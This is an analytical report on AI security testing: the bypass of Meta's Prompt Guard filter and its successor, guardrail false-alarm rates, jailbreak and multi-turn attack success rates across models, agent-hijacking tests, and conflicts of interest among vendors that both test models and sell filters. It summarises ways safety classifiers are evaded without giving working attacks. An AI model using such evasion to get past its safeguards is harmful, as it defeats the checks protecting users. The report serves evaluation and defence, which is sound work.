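In July 2024, Robust Intelligence wrote that Meta had acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. Cisco's later version of the post, *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier*, says that Meta "fixed it", but doesn't say how, or whether the fix applied to the original model.

The changes in its successor, Prompt Guard 2, are much better documented. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, Meta altered how the model divides text into pieces so that formatting tricks would disrupt it less, and changed the training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. Meta also more or less admitted that the first version had flagged too much. It dropped the separate injection label, which it had found "too broad to be useful", and limited the model to detecting explicit attempts to override instructions.

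To compare the versions of the filter, Meta set each one to raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless English prompts and counted the jailbreaks it caught. Meta also used AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents do ordinary tasks while someone tries to hijack them, and measured how many attacks each version prevented at a 3 percent loss in the agents' usefulness.

| Filter | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false alarms | AgentDojo attacks prevented |
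|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 88.7% | 78.4% |

The first version missed nearly four in five jailbreaks when Meta limited its false alarms to 1 percent. The new version does much better, but these are Meta's own measurements and the jailbreak test is private. Meta still warns that attackers may find ways around it. Researchers elsewhere have evaded several widely used filters, in some cases on every attempt.

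In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to move to the new version. The old one is still available, though, and Meta's download page for it listed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026. One automated system can download a model many times, so this isn't a count of users, but it suggests that a lot of software still relies on the original.

### Newer filters

Recent results on Li and Liu's harmless prompts look far better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces the filter LLaDA-Guard, which raised no false alarms on these prompts. ShieldGemma also raised none. Llama Guard 4, another Meta filter, wrongly flagged 2.65 percent of the prompts with three suspicious words, and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.54 percent. Granite did worst, wrongly flagging 1.77 percent of the prompts with one suspicious word and 10.62 percent (12 of 113) of those with three.

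Much of the apparent drop in false alarms since 2024 may be due to a difference in what the filters are designed to detect. Most of these filters look for harmful content, such as instructions for violence, so they are less likely to react to a word like "ignore". Llama Guard 3, an older filter of that kind, already did well on these prompts when Li and Liu tested it in 2024, though it missed too many injection attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* reports at most one false alarm per 113 prompts for it. The test also has the opposite fault to Priyanshu's, because all the prompts are harmless and a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

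### A vendor testing its rivals

Robust Intelligence had an interest in finding faults in free alternatives to its product. That interest is more likely to have affected which products it tested and which results it publicised than the accuracy of its findings. The company reported the problems to Nvidia and Meta, both acknowledged them, and anyone could download the software and repeat the tests.

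Priyanshu found the flaw in Prompt Guard by examining the model's internals, which he could do because Meta had released it. Outsiders couldn't examine Robust Intelligence's commercial firewall in the same way, but they could have tested it by sending it prompts. Li and Liu did this with Lakera Guard, a closed commercial filter, and found that it raised few false alarms but missed too many attacks. They did not include Robust Intelligence's firewall in their comparison, and it was not among the rivals in Meta's AgentDojo results.

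## The case for continuous outside testing, and the market for it

Robust Intelligence wanted customers to keep testing their models for as long as they used them, with tests written by outside specialists. It presented this as a defence against "AI risk", by which it meant the harm a business can suffer or cause by relying on a model. It divided this risk into three kinds. Security risk comes from attackers who fool a model, steal it or extract its data. Ethical risk arises when a model breaks laws or social norms, for instance by treating one group unfairly. Operational risk arises when a model works badly, often because the data has changed.

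The company kept renaming its field. In January 2023, Robust Intelligence (2023) called its aim "machine learning integrity". By May, it was writing about "AI integrity" and "AI risk", and Cisco's investment arm later listed it as a leader in "AI risk management". In June 2024, Robust Intelligence (2024) called the field "AI security". By then it used "integrity" for only one of its four groups of failures. The company probably changed the name as its customers' concerns changed. Expedia had wanted quality control, while companies putting chatbots online were worried about attackers.

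### The sales argument

Across its manual and blog posts, the company made five claims:

1. Tests on clean data miss many of the failures a model will have in use.
2. Models, data and attacks change, so a test result goes out of date.
3. A company that buys a model can't rely on the developer's own checks.
4. Automated tests find the failures that matter.
5. A customer can use the results to set up protection.

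The claim about clean data has good support, and some of the best evidence is recent. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) describes a Cisco study of 15 models from five developers. Single hostile prompts succeeded between 2.2 and 64.9 percent of the time, depending on the model, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded between 7.9 and 88.3 percent of the time. The higher rates are partly expected because the attacker gets more chances, but the ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores could easily pick the wrong one. Single prompts succeeded against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 34.1 percent of the time, yet it had the lowest rate of all the models in conversations.

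A customer could instead rely on monitoring the model in use, where the data is real. Robust Intelligence pointed out that monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which is a good reason to test before deployment. But the company's own continuous testing for predictive models used logs of past predictions, so it had the same limitation.

The claim that test results go out of date is also sound, at least when something has changed. Cisco cites the company's research on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a customer's own data. The research found that fine-tuned models were three times as vulnerable to jailbreaks and that the chance of a harmful answer rose more than 22-fold. Changing a setting can also affect results. In the 2026 study, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.3 to 43.5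 percent.

These results support Robust Intelligence's recommendation to test after every change. They are less relevant to its other recommendation, testing on a schedule. A schedule makes sense for a predictive model, because the incoming data can change without anyone touching the model, and for a rented model, because its developer may update it without notice. For a language model that stays the same, repeating the test is worthwhile only if the tester has added new attacks. Frequent testing also creates extra work, because some drift tests fail by chance and someone has to investigate each failure.

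Robust Intelligence pointed out a problem with relying on the developer. Companies were building on public models that others had built from shared software and data, so buyers could hardly tell what had gone into them. Developers also choose which scores to publish. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that captured the effect of Grok's reasoning mode.

However, the developer knows far more about the model than an outsider who can only send it inputs. The best reply is that the developer doesn't know what the buyer will later do with the model, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to a customer database. But that is a reason for the buyer to test the model, which it could do without an outside company. Expedia and JPMorgan Chase were testing models for their own businesses, so the company buying the tests was often the model's developer. Robust Intelligence supplied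 the tests, but its customers may have judged the results themselves.

The claim about automation is harder to judge. Software is faster and more consistent than people, and Robust Intelligence was right that manual testing depends on what each tester thinks to try. In one encouraging case, according to Warner, a pilot for the generative product's first paying customer revealed major vulnerabilities, and the customer immediately extended its contract. She doesn't say what the vulnerabilities were.

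However, a fixed set of tests finds only the kinds of failure that somebody has written a test for. Cisco now more or less accepts this. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, write that standard tests can't fully cover the risks specific to one organisation's application. Cisco's answer is "adaptive" red teaming. The customer describes in ordinary language what to test for, and the software studies the target, writes attacks and changes tactics based on the replies. This is closer to what a human tester does. To judge how much it helps, a buyer would want to see how many serious faults it finds that the standard tests miss, and how many a skilled person finds that both miss.

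The last claim, that test results can configure protection, was the most useful commercially. A press release on PR Newswire promised customers "custom-fit guardrails with a click". But Robust Intelligence also said that a single engine generated the hostile examples used to improve both its tests and its firewall, so both are likely to miss the same attacks.

Suppose a model is vulnerable to 100 kinds of attack and the engine tests for 80 of them. The first test reports 80 weaknesses, the customer switches on filters that stop all 80, and a second test finds nothing wrong, even though the other 20 kinds of attack still work. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks out of the data it uses to build the filters, or the customer can have another company do the second test.

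The company had a strong argument for testing repeatedly, but a much weaker one for buying the tests and the filter from the same supplier.

### Testing for a buyer, an opponent or the public

People use "third-party testing" for quite different jobs, which differ in who pays and who sees the results.

Robust Intelligence mostly tested for businesses that were going to use a model. Such a customer has good reason to want accurate results, since it will suffer if the model fails. But it has no duty to share them, so other companies using the same model may learn nothing. Sometimes the customer was a model developer. NEC, the Japanese technology company, said on Robust Intelligence's home page that the two were evaluating language models together as part of NEC's effort to deliver a Japanese one. Such work gives a developer useful outside help, but it is not the same as an independent check.

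Outside testers can also work for a developer's opponent. On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, alleging that they had used its work to train chatbots. Warner reports that Robust Intelligence advised on the lawsuit in 2024 and helped demonstrate how articles could be recovered from a model. Singer told her that anyone could extract complete articles from models like ChatGPT.

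Her profile for Sequoia, the company's investor, seems to be the only public account of this work. It doesn't identify who asked for the advice or whether they paid, although the finding plainly helps the newspaper. A tester in this position has reason to search hard and to dwell on the successes. One complete article is enough to show that a model can reproduce it, but a court can't tell how often this happens without knowing how many attempts failed. In a lawsuit, the other side can at least ask for that number.

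The third job is auditing for the public, and Illinois has passed a law that requires it. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, developers of the most compute-intensive models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still pays the auditor, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

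The audit is also narrow. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test the model or decide whether its safeguards are good enough, so a developer could pass by keeping modest promises. Trade groups including NetChoice called even this limited audit premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The Center replied that the 2028 start leaves time to develop both, and that the law will encourage people to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

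Robust Intelligence ordinarily served customers worried about lost revenue, leaks and embarrassing answers, not the catastrophes that SB 315 audits address, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The closest thing to such an audit that it offered the public was the AI Risk Database, a free collection of test results and risk scores for public models. By May 2023 the database covered more than 170,000 models, and outside researchers could add vulnerability reports.

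### Can a seller of protection be a neutral tester?

A company that sells filters benefits when its tests find faults. It can serve that interest without inventing faults, by choosing which products to test, what conditions to test them under, and what to recommend afterwards.

Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced the ranking, describe the method as "Fair, Unbiased Testing". Cisco tests the models without added guardrails, and the three recommend that companies add protections in actual use, which Cisco sells. The method is reasonable in that it tests the models under roughly the same conditions and Cisco publishes how it calculates the scores. But many customers will never use a model without added guardrails, so the scores may overstate their risk.

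The 2026 study has a similar gap. Its researchers concluded that if no model is safe against a persistent attacker, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". That may be right, but their figures are for models and don't show how well an outside filter would have stopped the same conversations. To support the recommendation, Cisco would need to repeat the attacks with its guardrails switched on and report the false alarms as well.

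Cisco also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Cisco had invested in the model makers Cohere and Mistral. On November 23, 2026, Cisco (2026) announced Shirudo, an open-source security project with OpenAI. There is little sign that these ties have softened its results, and a Mistral model did worst in Cisco's earlier study of eight downloadable models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that doesn't sell a rival firewall, ranked some of the developers in a broadly similar order. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up much better than Google's and xAI's.

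A company that sells protection can test models accurately, and its commercial interest may even make it more persistent, but it is hard to call it neutral. That may not matter much to a buyer choosing between models if the method is open and someone else has obtained similar results, but it matters a great deal to a buyer deciding whether it needs a filter at all. Cisco was not the only company with this conflict, since CalypsoAI, another security company, also published model rankings while selling its own testing.

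### Customers, partners and standards

Before the sale, the company could show an impressive list of customers. Cisco's investment arm named the payroll company ADP, the US Department of Defense and Cisco itself, in addition to the customers from the early years, and the PR Newswire release added IBM. Such lists show that large organisations signed contracts, but not how much they paid or how widely they used the product. Cisco was also an investor, so its name is weaker evidence than the others.

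Robust Intelligence used partnerships to make its software available in products its customers already used. When a developer registered a new model in MLflow, a popular tool from the data company Databricks, the tests could start automatically. F5, which sells software for delivering and protecting web applications, offered Robust Intelligence's firewall on its cloud platform. In 2023 the research firm Gartner named the company a "representative vendor" in a category for explaining and monitoring models, though Gartner stated in a disclaimer that it was not endorsing anyone. Robust Intelligence welcomed the listing but insisted that its approach was fundamentally different from that of others in the category.

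The company also helped write the standards that its products cited. By its own account, it co-wrote a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for NIST, the US standards agency, and contributed to a list of the ten main security concerns for language model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. It then sold reports that matched a customer's results to both. This is fairly normal, because standards bodies need people who know the attacks, but a company that helps define a problem may define it as something its product detects. Robust Intelligence said that testing before deployment could measure or reduce six of OWASP's ten concerns, so the list was not limited to what such testing could address.

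The same post called model validation "an explicit regulatory requirement" in the EU's AI Act and in a White House executive order. But a requirement to test doesn't guarantee a demanding test. SiliconANGLE pointed out that the EU law calls for testing against attacks without specifying which attacks or how long the test conversations should be.

### The sale to Cisco

Cisco announced in August 2024 that it intended to buy Robust Intelligence. SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* reported that the companies had not disclosed the price. Warner later put it at $400 million and wrote that Singer had received three other offers. The figure is plausible, and Sequoia was in a position to know, but Cisco doesn't appear to have confirmed it. If it's right, the price was about nine times the $44 million Robust Intelligence had announced raising.

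An update to Cisco's original announcement, *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), says that Cisco had completed the purchase by September 24, 2024, while a later Cisco page says October. The September date is more reliable because Cisco reported it as news in that update.

Cisco already owned part of Robust Intelligence and was a customer before the acquisition, so it probably knew the product better than most buyers would. In the acquisition announcement, Cisco described Robust Intelligence as part of its investment portfolio, and CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup* reported that Cisco had been funding it for two years. That funding would have come after the December 2021 round, so it may partly explain why some databases list higher totals.

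Singer told Warner that language models were growing faster than his company could. Cisco could build the firewall into network equipment and security products that companies already owned, so that traffic to a chatbot would pass through it without each customer installing it separately.

Other security companies made similar purchases. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy Protect AI, as did Check Point for Lakera, the maker of Lakera Guard, and F5, the former partner, for CalypsoAI. These deals made it harder for buyers to find a specialist tester not owned by a security vendor.

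### AI Defense

The products are now part of Cisco AI Defense, introduced in 2025, which combines the testing and guardrails with tools that find the AI systems a company uses and scan their components. Narcisi (2026) reports in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that AI Defense has about 400 to 500 customers. This is a respectable number for a product less than two years old, though small for a company of Cisco's size.

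On November 9, 2026, Cisco announced that it would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to plan and write attacks in its adaptive tests. Customers choose the target and the objective but don't get open access to the model. Cisco's software allows tests only on targets that the customer has permission to attack, and links each test to a named operator. At the time, the feature was still "coming soon" for selected companies.

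A stronger attacking model should find more weaknesses, but using Mythos complicates the claim that buyers need someone other than the developer to test their models. If Cisco uses it to test a customer's chatbot that runs on Claude, one Anthropic model is helping to test another. There's no evidence that Mythos would attack Claude less aggressively, and Cisco runs the test. But the two models may overlook similar kinds of attacks, so a customer might sensibly ask for attacks from another developer's model as well.

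### Foundation AI

Much of the research team went into Foundation AI, which mainly builds AI for people who defend computer networks, whereas Robust Intelligence protected AI systems from attack and error. The group's first model, which Cisco announced at the launch in 2025, was a version of Meta's Llama trained further on security data. Cisco's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* (2026), released on January 28, is a later version that works through a problem in steps.

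In July 2026 the group introduced Antares, a family of small models that search a company's code for known vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026), in Cisco's testing Antares scanned 500 collections of code in about 15 minutes for less than $1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost more than $100. Cisco said the models were about as accurate as much larger ones, but it measured this on its own new benchmark. It offered two versions to verified defenders and kept the most capable one for its own products. At the launch of Foundation AI, Singer had said everything the group built would eventually be available to the community, Techzine reported. Cisco may still release the third version, but for now the group is less open than he promised.

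Foundation AI also tests other companies' models, most recently with Sec-ACE. But it develops models itself, so it doesn't really meet the condition in Goel's endorsement that someone other than the developers should maintain such tests. The benchmark's design is a better reason to trust it than the endorsement, because the tasks are open and software checks many of the answers against an exact solution, which leaves Cisco less room to favour anyone. Another AI system judges repairs to faulty code, but Cisco also reports whether the original attack still works.

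In Sec-ACE's first results, Yang and Karbasi report that none of the 28 models leads in every kind of task. But ten of the models have no scores for attacking systems, in eight cases because their developers refuse such tasks or don't serve them. Those ten hold seven of the eight best scores for defence, so the benchmark can't show whether some of the strongest defenders are also the strongest attackers.
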